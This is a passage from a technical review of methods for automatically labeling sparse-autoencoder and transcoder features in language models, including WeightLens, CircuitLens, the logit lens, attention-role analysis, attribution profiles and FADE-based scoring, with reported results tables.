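Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that without step 3, noise in the middle layers would compound and quickly spoil the labels of later features. As a rough illustration, if each feature copied its label from a single feature in the layer before, and 5% of the copies went wrong, only about 28% of the labels would still be right after 25 copies.

Step 3 can stop this, because the program tests every inherited token again on the new feature. A token that got onto an upstream list by accident is dropped unless it also activates the later feature. But retesting can't restore a missing token. If a later feature for scientific charts got most of its input from the matplotlib feature, it would inherit "receptor" and none of the plotting words. "Receptor" might well pass the test by activating the later feature through the matplotlib feature. The later feature would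 then have a validated label that almost nobody would connect with charts. The plotting words could still reach it through another neighbor, such as the layer 2 feature, but only if that connection was also strong enough to stand out.

Combining methods can fill such gaps, but it can also preserve errors. Golimblevskaia and colleagues combine WeightLens with a method that describes groups of activating texts. They instruct the explainer model to always include the validated tokens, even if these don't fit naturally with the other descriptions. This would usefully keep "receptor" next to a description of plotting code for the matplotlib feature, but for a feature that responds to position, it would add unrelated words to a label that might otherwise have been right.

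Errors spread more easily through labels in words, because an explainer model can build on a neighbor's label without anyone checking it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues noticed that their automatic labels had missed the role of position in the two attention subcomponents. An explainer model given such labels as evidence would probably describe the next component by topic as well, and a reader would have no sign that the topic came from an error in a neighbor's label.

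It would help to mark each label with how well it predicted its own feature, so the explainer model could give less weight to neighbors with doubtful labels. A program could also go over the features several times, revising each label using its neighbors' latest ones. But the labels might come to agree with one another without becoming more accurate, because after the first round each label partly repeats the evidence for the others. To catch this, someone would have to test the labels against the features' actual behavior between rounds.

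## What do a feature's direct effects on tokens and attention reveal?

A feature's decoder vector can change the model's output directly, when the unembedding matrix converts part of the vector into higher or lower logits, and indirectly, when later layers respond to the vector. The direct effect on tokens takes only one matrix multiplication to compute, so WeightLens and many other labeling methods include it. Liu and Deng also computed an indirect effect, the vector's effect on the attention heads in the next layer.

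### From a decoder vector to a list of tokens

Researchers call the first calculation vocabulary projection, or the logit lens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, as a way to see what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. For a single feature, it ranks every token by the dot product of the feature's decoder vector and the token's unembedding vector. The ranking is the same for every text because the feature's activation multiplies every score by the same positive number. The feature promotes the tokens at the top and suppresses those at the bottom. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows how Neuronpedia displays both groups of tokens beside a feature's activation examples.

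A promoted token doesn't always become more likely, because its probability also depends on the logits of the other tokens. Suppose "water", "flour" and "salt" each have a probability of one third, and a feature adds 2 to the logits of "water" and "flour" but only 1 to that of "salt". The probability of "salt" then falls to about 16%.

A person or an explainer model labels the feature by looking for what the top tokens in the list have in common. One feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" near the top, which suggests the label "cold". Another has "Ex", "ex", "exh" and "EXC", but it is hard to tell from these tokens whether the feature completes a particular word or helps spell any word that starts with "ex".

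Even a familiar word in a feature's list of top tokens can be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) points out that every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding table, so a high score for "bug" could relate to software or to insects. The neighboring tokens on the list may show which sense applies. Simple effects can also be hard to see in a short list. Some features in GPT-2 small raise the logits of roughly half the vocabulary, such as the tokens that don't begin with a space, but this is hard to tell from the top ten alone.

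### Features that act through later layers

A feature can strongly affect the output without having a direct effect on any token. Imagine a three-dimensional residual stream in which every unembedding vector has a zero in the third dimension. A feature with decoder vector (0, 0, 1) then has zero projection onto every token's unembedding vector. But suppose a later feature has encoder vector (0, 0, 2), no offset and decoder vector (3, 0, 0), and the unembedding vector of "salt" is (1, 0, 0). When the first feature fires with strength 1, the later one fires with strength 2 and adds 6 to the logit of "salt".

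In a real model the projections wouldn't be exactly zero, so the first feature would still have a top ten, made up of tokens that overlap with it slightly by chance.

In *Query Lens*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026) measured how well the projection matches what a feature does. They steered SAE features on 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. In GPT-2 small, the projection's top 25 contained an average of 12.6% of these tokens, about three. In three newer models it contained between 6% and 8%. The projection does much better than chance, since two random lists of 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would overlap by about 0.05%. The test also counts only exact matches, so "freezer" gets no credit for "freezers". Still, someone who read the projection as a list of what the feature promotes would usually be wrong about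 most of the tokens.

Lee and colleagues then added the indirect routes. At each later attention part and MLP, they estimated how the output would change in response to a small change in the input, and used these estimates to carry the decoder vector up to the unembedding table. The results for one set of SAEs on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, depend on how far the feature is from the output:

| Layer | Direct projection | Adding routes through one later part | Adding all routes |
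|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the direct projection finds almost none of the tokens that steering promotes. At layer 22, it does better than the more complete calculations. Lee and colleagues attribute the layer 22 result to noise. The responses of later layers vary from text to text, and near the output the indirect effects are too small to make up for that extra variation. Unlike the direct projection, their calculation also needs a sample of text.

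The gap can be larger for transcoders. For features in Qwen3-4B, the direct projection found 1.3% of the promoted tokens, while the full calculation found 6.9%.

An older explanation for the failure is that models represent the same thing differently at different depths, so the unembedding table works only for the last layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) corrects for this with a learned translation for each layer. This helps with whole residual streams, but Lee and colleagues found it scored no better than the plain projection on single features. They suspect that a translation trained on sums of many features doesn't work as well on one feature alone.

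### Which features have a coherent list?

If many lists are meaningless, it would help to know which ones to trust. Liu and Deng propose a way to sort them that needs neither texts nor an explainer model. They studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using four projections:

| Projection | Weights it combines | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | encoder vector and token embeddings | which tokens help activate the feature |
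| Output tokens | decoder vector and unembedding vectors | which tokens the feature promotes |
| Query | decoder vector and a head's query matrix | how the feature changes where the head attends from this position |
| Key | decoder vector and a head's key matrix | how the feature changes the attention that this position receives |

The heads in the last two rows are those in the layer directly after the SAE. For the two token projections, Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its list passes three tests:

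- **Similar spelling.** They compare each pair among the top ten tokens by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to the length of the longer one. "http" and "https" score 0.8, while "red" and "blue" score 0.
- **Similar embeddings.** The model's own vectors for the top ten tokens have to point in similar directions, as measured by their average cosine similarity.
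- **Concentrated scores.** They convert the top 100 scores to probabilities and compute the entropy, which is low when a few tokens dominate.

The scores had no natural gaps where a cutoff would belong, so Liu and Deng inspected features by hand at various settings. They then set each output-side cutoff at the median for a layer two thirds of the way up the model and applied the same values to every other layer. For the input side, they used an early layer instead.

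On the output side, an average of 24.0% of features per layer pass these cutoffs in Gemma 2 2B, and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend largely on the cutoffs. In the 9B model, the share would be about 50% with cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 10% at the 75th. The pattern across layers is more informative because it barely changes over that range. In both models it is U-shaped, with many coherent lists in the early and late layers and fewer in the middle.

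The cutoffs also differ between models. For output tokens in Gemma 2 9B, the entropy has to be below 0.55, about that of a 76–24 split between two tokens. In Llama the cutoff is 2.91, about that of an even spread over 18 tokens, so a "semantic" feature in Llama can have a much more diffuse effect than one in Gemma. On the input side, tiny differences in entropy can change the test's result, because the cutoff for Gemma 2 9B is 4.6050 and a perfectly even spread over 100 tokens gives 4.6052.

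To check the sorting, Liu and Deng showed the top five tokens of each sampled feature to Llama-3-70B-Instruct and asked whether they expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers matched the test results about 91% of the time. Guessing would have matched about 50%, since half of the features had passed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement.

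However, the judge saw only features that had passed all three tests or failed all three, so the agreement doesn't cover the hard cases in between. Under the judge's instructions, a list of colors is coherent, but such a list could easily fail the spelling test and still pass the other two. So more features probably have a meaningful list than pass all three tests.

### Shared and separate embedding tables

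In Llama, the share of features that pass on the output-token projection rises from almost none in the first layers to over 50% in the last. On the input-token projection, many features pass in the first layers and hardly any after the first third of the model. Early features thus tend to align with the tokens the model receives, and late ones with the tokens it predicts.

Gemma has a U on both sides because it uses one table for both embedding and unembedding. An early feature that detects the word "cold" has an encoder vector that points along the embedding of "cold". In Gemma's SAEs, a feature's decoder vector usually points in a similar direction to its encoder vector (the average cosine similarity is about 0.8, though only about 0.55 in early layers). Since the embedding of "cold" is also its unembedding vector, the word appears at the top of the feature's output list too. Llama uses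 separate tables, so a feature can align with the embedding of "cold" without aligning with its unembedding vector.

The early half of Gemma's U may therefore consist largely of features that recognize tokens, like the early ones in Llama. Someone labeling an early Gemma feature from its output list might write "promotes the word 'cold'" when the feature mostly indicates that the word was in the input. The shared table may not be the whole explanation, because Llama's SAEs are a different set, with twice as many features per layer and less similar encoder and decoder vectors.

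### Does removing a feature change its top token?

A coherent list is only a prediction about the model's behavior, so Liu and Deng tested such predictions for 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers, eight in Gemma 2 9B and eight in Llama. They ran the model on the text that activates each feature most, set the feature's activation to zero where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top output token. For comparison, they removed a feature from the same layer that had failed all three tests, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fired at the same position.

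Removing the semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in the logit ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. If no other logit changed, a 0.8 change would alter the token's odds by a factor of about 2.2, and a 7.1 change by a factor of more than 1,000.

This is good evidence that the list identifies a token the feature affects, even in early layers. The size of the gap is less meaningful, because both removals were scored on the semantic feature's top token, which the comparison feature had no particular reason to affect. The test also used the text on which the semantic feature fires most strongly, where the comparison feature may have fired only weakly. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder vectors but not the activations that multiply them. They also report the size of the change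 without its direction, so the test doesn't establish that the feature promotes the token.

Setting a feature's activation to zero can't show which tokens make it fire, so the input list needs a different kind of test, such as the one in WeightLens.

A coherent list also doesn't guarantee a correct label. In Turner and colleagues' tiny model, Arabic tokens were at the top of the French feature's list.

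### Features that direct attention

About three quarters of the features in Gemma fail the joint test on the output side, and some of them may mainly influence where the next layer's heads attend. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each earlier one, and their dot product is the attention score before normalization. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into contributions from pairs of features. If feature 1 is active at the current position and feature 2 at an earlier one, the pair contributes

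a₁ × a₂ × (Q d₁) · (K d₂)

up to a constant, where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. (Further terms cover offsets and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.) The head then converts the scores for all positions into shares that add up to 1.

Liu and Deng compute the fixed part of this expression for every pair of features in an SAE, which is about 268 million pairs per head in Gemma 2 9B. They then simulate a competition in which one feature acts as the query and all the SAE's features act as keys, and define two roles:

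- A **query specialist** gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to just ten features, in at least one head.
- A **key hub** receives more than 25% of the simulated attention, on average, from the ten features that attend to it most, again in at least one head.

By these definitions, query specialists make up 54% of the features in Gemma 2 9B, 40% in Gemma 2 2B and 10% in Llama. Key hubs are much rarer, at 6%, 3% and 1% respectively.

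The simulation differs from a real run in two ways that affect these shares. It makes each feature compete with all 16,384 features, while on an actual text only a few hundred are active. Liu and Deng also normalize each decoder vector separately, as if that feature made up the entire residual stream. This makes its scores larger than they would be in a mixture of features, and larger scores concentrate the simulated attention on fewer features. They show that normalizing this way hardly changes how features rank, but a 95% cutoff also depends on the size of the scores.

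The results from removing features are more convincing. When Liu and Deng removed query specialists, the attention from the position where the feature fired changed by a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the layer. That is comparable to a 50–50 split between two positions shifting to about 57–43 at the low end and 80–20 at the high end. Removing a query specialist had a larger effect than removing a comparison feature in 93% to 100% of pairs, and the typical ratio between the two effects ranged from 43 to 2,161.

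Removing a key hub changed the average attention from later positions 9 to 37 times as much as removing a comparison feature, and the hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs. The absolute changes were small, at 0.01 to 0.3 percentage points. But the average covers all later positions, typically 50 to 80 of them, and the hub may have been irrelevant to most of them. If one position out of 60 accounted for all of an average change of 0.1 points, its own attention would have changed by 6 points. These comparisons again match features by decoder length but not by activation, so the ratios probably exaggerate the difference.

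In the Gemma models and Llama's later layers, semantic features tend to have lower attention scores than other features, and the features with the highest scores are disproportionately non-semantic. The relation reverses in Llama's early layers, where features that recognize input tokens can have higher attention scores than the others. So for much of the network, vocabulary projection works worst on the features most involved in attention.

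The roles also depend on which layer comes next. Gemma 2 alternates between layers that attend only to nearby tokens and layers that attend to the full text, and the number of specialists rises and falls in the same alternating pattern. A feature that isn't a specialist for the next layer might be one for the layer after that. Liu and Deng look only at the next layer, so they miss features whose output stays in the residual stream until a later head uses it.

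### What a label for an attention role needs

The label "query specialist" describes only a feature's general role in attention. A useful label also has to specify which features the feature pairs with, which head is involved, whether the pair raises or lowers attention, and what the head copies as a result.

Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. "Correct answer" features are active on the option "1945", and other features at the end of the prompt indicate that the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Together, these features raise the attention score, and the attention heads copy forward information about the option's letter, "B". When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on that option and added them to another, the model's answer changed. A label based on activations might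 well also be "correct answers", but it would leave out that the feature determines which option the model picks, and how.

The label should name the attention head because the same pair of features can have opposite effects in different heads. When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, a "yellow" feature at one position and a "banana" feature at the other raise attention in some heads and lower it in others. The heads where attention rises lead toward the answer "Yes", and those where it falls lead toward "No".

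Labels based on the attended tokens would often fail, because a token's position can hold features that the token itself doesn't suggest. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head that attends from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", back to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied features for Zambia to that position, and the later head tends to connect a place with something that doesn't belong with it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

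A feature's role in a head can also be broader than its usual label. Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the key matrix of a head that selects answers, and looked for features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but this head treats them alike. For that head, "content to repeat next" might be a better label than "correct answer".

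Such labels are hard to write from the weights alone. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* lists the strongest feature pairs for heads in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using existing labels. One head pairs "faces or facial features" with "various sounds and noises", and a feature for numerical patterns in lists appears in many of the top pairs. Some of these connections may be interference, and the post also cites poor labels as a cause. Even a sensible pair would explain only where the head attends. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that determine a head's attention aren't necessarily the ones whose information it copies, so the label has to draw on both sets.

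## How are features explained when their connections depend on context?

Many features fire on a word only when certain words come before it. A feature might fire on "then" in "If it rains, then", but not in "and then it rained". WeightLens can't label a feature like this, because it runs each candidate token alone, and neither "If" nor "then" would activate the feature by itself.

The fixed weights give only part of the explanation. "If" reaches the feature through an attention head, so its contribution also depends on the head's attention score, which changes with the text. A large fixed weight shows that "If" would excite the feature if the head copied it, but it doesn't show when the head will copy it.

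The number of paths between two features is also a problem. Information can pass through several heads in a row, and Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features. Gemma 2 2B has eight heads per layer. Between a layer 0 feature and a layer 12 feature, information can go through any one of the eight heads, or skip them all, in each of 12 layers. That makes 9¹² paths, or about 282 billion, each with its own fixed weight.

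### Reading a rule from the weights

A feature's weights can still suggest a rule when only one attention head separates it from the tokens. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* looks for such rules in GPT-2 small, using SAE features from the output of single attention heads. For each feature, the method finds the 100 input features that would activate it most if the head copied them. For each of these, it finds the 100 features whose activity at the current position most increases the head's attention to that input feature. It can then rank the 10,000 resulting pairs by the product of the two strengths.

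For one feature in the first layer, the top pair is "If" at an earlier position and "then" at the current one. Its activation examples include matching text, such as "If that's his attitude, then". About 100 pairs are enough to describe most features well, but that is too many for a useful label. The test was also fairly easy, because it measured how well the rules separated a feature's 100 strongest activations from 100 texts on which it did not activate. The rules fit worse in later layers, where context matters most.

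Even in the first layer, a pair of tokens can be too simple to explain when a feature fires. An attention head divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier positions, so one token can take attention away from another. For example, one feature fires on "com" after "://", as in a web address. If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. This is hard to notice from activation examples, because they show only text on which the feature fired. Another feature tends to fire more strongly the more often the word "games" has appeared, a pattern that no single pair of tokens can express.

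### From a sentence to a pattern

Golimblevskaia and colleagues take a different approach in CircuitLens, the companion to WeightLens. They run the model on real text and trace what reached the feature each time it fired. For each feature, the program does the following:

1. It draws 100 sentences on which the feature fires, from weak activations to strong ones.
2. For each sentence, it computes how much each attention head contributed from each earlier token, and keeps the outliers.
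3. It masks every token except those that activated the feature and those that contributed strongly through attention.
4. It lets the model continue the text for up to 15 tokens, and computes how much the feature contributed to the logit of each token that the model wrote.
5. It groups the sentences by what contributed to the feature's activation.
6. It asks an explainer model to label each group from the masked sentences.
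7. It asks the explainer model to merge the group labels into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

Most activations are weak, so step 1 doesn't sample them uniformly. The program sorts them into 20 bins by strength and gives each activation in a bin of n activations a weight of 1/n^0.9, so the bin's total weight is n^0.1. Suppose there were only two bins, with 10,000 weak activations and 100 strong ones. The strong bin would hold 1% of the activations, but the first draw would have about a 39% chance of coming from it. The explainer model therefore gets many strong examples as well as weak ones.

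After the masking in step 3, the explainer model receives short fragments instead of sentences. The prompt's example includes "helps to", "able to" and "purpose [...] is to", where the dots stand for four or more missing tokens. The correct answer for this example is the preposition "to" in phrases about purpose or about making an action possible. Golimblevskaia and colleagues instruct the model to look for repeated words and punctuation before meaning, and to answer "No concept found" if nothing recurs.

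With masking, the explainer model doesn't have to guess which words mattered. But it also can't correct a mistake in the tracing, because the rest of the sentence is hidden and the prompt includes an instruction not to assume any further context.

The tracing can go wrong because step 2 credits a token with everything in the residual stream at its position, including what earlier heads copied there from other positions. In the "Ivory Coast" example from Luger and colleagues, a head attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had put features for Zambia at that position. A masked version of that text could keep "a" and drop "Zambia".

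### Grouping sentences by their contributors

A feature may fire for unrelated reasons in different texts, and even two texts on the same topic can activate it by different routes. CircuitLens groups texts by comparing these routes. For each sentence, it records the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation, along with how many tokens back each head attended.

Take the invented feature that fires on "of" after a unit of measurement, and suppose that two texts have these contributors:

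| Text | Contributors |
|---|---|
| "three cups of" | units feature, "of" feature, a head reaching one token back |
| "three cups full of" | units feature, "of" feature, the same head reaching two tokens back, containers feature |

The overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of contributors that the sets share divided by the number of different contributors in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 2/5 = 0.4

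The head counts as two different contributors because it attended to positions at different distances. If the program ignored distance, the sets would share three of four contributors, an overlap of 0.75. Recording the distance makes sense for a feature that depends on the previous word, but it can separate texts that differ only in word order or length when the feature depends on a word anywhere earlier in the sentence.

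Before comparing the sets, the program drops contributors that appear in too few of the sentences, but it has no filter for those that appear nearly everywhere. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found three features in layers 6 to 8 that contributed to most of the sentences in two of their case studies and were hard to interpret. Adding three such features to both sets above would raise the overlap from 2/5 to 5/8, even though a person could not name anything more that the texts have in common.

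A clustering algorithm then groups sentences with enough overlap and treats the rest as outliers. The researchers have to choose how similar the sentences in a group must be, but they don't have to set the number of groups in advance.

### Something already mentioned

Feature 619 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on words for many different things. These words fall into groups whose members have something in common, but Golimblevskaia and colleagues found no general pattern in the activations. The contributions through attention showed that, in each case, the text had already mentioned the thing explicitly or had marked it with a word like "the", "this", "former" or "latter". The feature seems to fire when a text refers back to something.

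A list of tokens couldn't label this feature, since almost any noun can refer back to something. The feature wouldn't activate on "company" alone, but it might if the word had already appeared. An explainer model could also miss the pattern in ordinary activation examples, because the feature fires on such varied words and nothing in the examples marks the earlier mention as important.

But the researchers themselves noticed the pattern by looking across the groups. The program labels each group separately, and the explainer model no longer has the fragments when it merges the labels. If the group labels described kinds of things, such as companies and diseases, the merged label could easily be a list of topics that leaves out the pattern of referring back.

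### A feature that fires on "on" and helps write "the basis of"

Feature 91 in layer 21 shows why the program also follows the output. It fires on tokens like "on" and on certain verbs, so someone who saw only the activation examples might label it "the preposition 'on'". But it mainly helps the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

In one example, the input ends mid-sentence with work that "shall be conducted on", and the model continues with "the basis of the results". In another, the input states that someone has proposed a new mechanism. The model begins a new sentence, and a few tokens in, the feature contributes to the words "based on".

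These phrases are hard to find by looking one token ahead. The token after "on" is "the", which could begin almost anything, and the proposed mechanism needs several more tokens before "based on" appears. For most features, though, looking one token ahead catches most of the effect. Features in early layers rarely contribute directly to the output, and when they do, the effect usually stops at the next token. In deeper layers, the next token still receives most of the influence, but some features affect several tokens.

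The traced contributions don't show that the model would have written something else without the feature. If other features promote "the basis of" just as strongly, removing this one would change little.

### How many groups, and at what cost?

The average number of groups per feature varies with depth:

| Layer | Groups per feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 |
| 7 | 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 21 | 2.95 |

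Features in layer 0 have no earlier features to drive them, so their routes can differ only in the layer's own attention heads. Golimblevskaia and colleagues take the high figure for layer 7 as clear evidence that its features have several meanings. That conclusion may be too strong, because their settings also split features that have one meaning. For example, one feature fires on color words, mostly when they describe clothing. The program put white clothes in one group and green or black boxes and bags in another, and left a grey mouse and a blue frock as outliers. A slightly looser setting put them all in a single group, which the researchers found clearer.

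Grouping is more useful for the layer 21 feature that helps the model write the names of body parts, because that describes only one of its groups. In a second group, the contributors include features for dashes and for expressions like "by-the-book", and in a third, features for abbreviations and for tokens such as "@". If one of these uses dominates the strongest activations, an explainer model that receives only those activations will describe that use and miss the others. Layer 12, where WeightLens did worst, also has the largest share of features for which the program finds only outliers and no groups.

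These steps take much more computing than reading weights. Recording the activations for 24 million tokens takes about five hours on one A100 graphics processor, and the recordings can be reused for every feature. For each 1,000 features, tracing the inputs and grouping the sentences takes another eight hours, and following the output for 15 tokens adds about 12. At that rate, the roughly 426,000 transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B would take one processor almost a year, not counting the time an explainer model needs to write the labels.

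### Attribution profiles

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, trace a unit's activation all the way back to the input tokens, which avoids giving a position credit for what earlier heads copied there. Their units are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method would also work with transcoder features. On each prompt, a neuron gets an attribution profile with two parts. If a is its activation, xᵢ the embedding of input token i, and yⱼ the logit of a possible next token j, these are:

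- input attribution of token i = xᵢ · (∂a/∂xᵢ)
- output contribution to token j = a × (∂yⱼ/∂a)

Arora and colleagues compute these gradients with the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts fixed at their values for the prompt, so each gradient includes the neuron's effect through every remaining path. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and gradients of 0.5 for "Austin" and −0.25 for "Texas" adds 2 to the "Austin" logit and subtracts 1 from the "Texas" logit.

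CircuitLens covers only tokens that the model went on to generate. An attribution profile also covers likely tokens that the model didn't generate, so it can show what a neuron suppresses. A neuron's activation doesn't show whether the neuron promotes or suppresses a token. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image networks, where a very active unit can work against the network's answer.

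Arora and colleagues group neurons with similar profiles and have explainer models write one label for what activates each group and another for how the group affects the output. On questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one group gets its input mainly from the word "capital" and promotes the names of state capitals. When they switched this group off, the model's top answer changed from "Austin" to "Texas". This shows that the answer depended on the group, which the traced contributions in CircuitLens don't show.

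### How far back does the explanation lie?

Arora and colleagues also used the profiles to test whether nearby preceding tokens explain why a neuron fires. For 128 random neurons in each layer, they found the 20 passages that activated each neuron most strongly, searching 1,000 web documents cut to 128 tokens each. They then measured how much of the input attribution went to the nearest preceding tokens. The nearest eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and they explained less and less in later layers.

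These shares leave out the special token that begins every text, which receives most of the attribution in later layers. Arora and colleagues suspect this is related to attention sinks, a known tendency of heads to attend to the first token by default. Leaving the token out is reasonable, since it is the same in every text and can't explain why a neuron fires on one text and not another. Cutting the documents to 128 tokens, by contrast, hides any influence from further back. The result is also about neurons, and nobody has shown that transcoder features depend on distant tokens to the same degree.

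If a feature refers back to something in an earlier sentence, CircuitLens probably misses that trigger. Golimblevskaia and colleagues split their corpus into single sentences, so the earlier mention would be missing from the text the program analyzes.

A feature can also affect predictions at later positions. For each token in 100 documents, Arora and colleagues found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. In layer 0, that neuron was at an earlier position more than half the time. A list of promoted tokens describes a feature's effect on the very next token, so it is especially unsuited to explaining features in early layers.

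### What depends on the chosen texts

A traced contribution is causal in a limited sense, because it measures what fed into an activation on a given text. It varies with the input, so the labels depend on the corpus, as they do with activation examples. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that adding the tokens from WeightLens makes the labels less sensitive to the choice of corpus.

Both methods also treat the attention pattern as given, so they can show which tokens a head copied from but not why it attended to them. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with another "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which explains little. CircuitLens would probably keep "Sally" and mask the first "Aunt", although that word is the reason the head attends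 to "Sally" rather than another name.

Kamath and colleagues recovered the missing step by splitting the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Some heads responded to a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that feature only from the calculation of the attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

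## Do connection-based labels predict better when a feature fires?

A good label should let someone write new texts that make the feature fire and recognize which existing texts will. Golimblevskaia and colleagues tested WeightLens and CircuitLens labels against labels from activation examples on both tasks. The connection-based labels were better for writing texts, but WeightLens labels often missed part of what makes a feature fire.

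### Four scores for one label

The comparison uses *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a scoring method from the same group. *FADE* defines four scores, each from 0 to 1, and uses a language model as the judge.

For **clarity**, the judge writes texts from the label alone. A program then compares the feature's activation on these texts with its activation on random real sentences. If P is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation,

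clarity = |2P − 1|

A score of 0 means the written texts activate the feature no better than random sentences do. For a feature that doesn't fire on nearly all random sentences, clarity is roughly the share of written texts that activate it (counting ties as half).

For **responsiveness**, the judge rates real sentences 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they express the label's concept. The program discards sentences rated 1 and applies the same formula to the other two groups. Puri and colleagues used 500 sentences per feature, 50 from its strongest activations and 450 spread over the rest of its activation range.

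**Purity** uses the same ratings. The program sorts the sentences from strongest to weakest activation. At each sentence that matches the label, it calculates what share of the sentences up to that point match. Purity is the average of these shares.

For **faithfulness**, the program rescales the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 while the model continues a text, and the judge checks the continuations for the concept. If R₀ is the share that contain it when the feature is off, and R is the highest share at any setting,

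faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

A label can be clear without being pure. WeightLens labeled the matplotlib feature in Gemma 2 2B with "receptor", which does activate it, but missed the plotting code. Suppose the judge rates 100 sentences against that label, with these invented activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Matches "receptor"? |
|---|---|---|
| Code that draws a bar chart | 9 | no |
| A sentence about hormone receptors | 8 | yes |
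| Code that draws a histogram | 7 | no |
| A sentence about nerve receptors | 6 | yes |
| 96 unrelated sentences | 0 | no |

If every text that the judge writes about receptors activates the feature, clarity is close to 1. Responsiveness is also high, at 0.97, because the two matching sentences rank above nearly all the others. But purity is only 0.5, because the matches rank second and fourth. Someone with this label could easily make the feature fire but would fail to predict half of its strongest activations.

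Conversely, Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was labeled "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high, but its clarity was low because texts about belts in general don't activate the feature.

### WeightLens is clearer but less pure

Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 transcoder features per layer in ten layers of Gemma 2 2B. One baseline was the labels on Neuronpedia. The other, MaxAct*, finds the 1,000 texts in 2.3 billion tokens that activate a feature most strongly and gives an explainer model a random 15 of them.

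Each cell below gives the average scores for WeightLens, Neuronpedia and MaxAct*, in that order. These WeightLens labels contain only the tokens that activate a feature.

| Layer | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 / 0.61 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.60 / 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.65 / 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.72 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.65 / 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.42 / 0.30 / 0.38 | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.54 / 0.55 |
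| 12 | 0.47 / 0.28 / 0.33 | 0.76 / 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.80 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.68 / 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.61 / 0.40 / 0.49 | 0.80 / 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.51 / 0.61 / 0.65 |
| All ten layers | 0.63 / 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.75 | 0.54 / 0.65 / 0.67 |

WeightLens has the highest clarity and the lowest purity in every layer. It leads on responsiveness from layer 12 onward but ties or trails in earlier layers. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low purity to cases like the matplotlib feature and to features that depend on context.

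When a feature's label also lists the tokens that the feature promotes, clarity falls in all ten layers, from 0.63 to 0.56 on average. The judge probably writes some of its texts around the promoted tokens, which don't necessarily activate the feature. When an explainer model turns the longer list into a phrase, clarity rises to 0.59. So the lead over the baselines doesn't come only from using a bare list of words as the label.

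### CircuitLens and the choice of text

CircuitLens starts from activation examples and uses connections to decide which words the explainer model sees. Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran it on two samples of text. The smaller has 24 million tokens, from which the program draws activations of every strength. The larger is the MaxAct* sample of 2.3 billion tokens, from which it draws only strong activations. These are averages over the same ten layers, using the version of CircuitLens that also follows the model's output:

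| Labels | Tokens searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens tokens | 24 million | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
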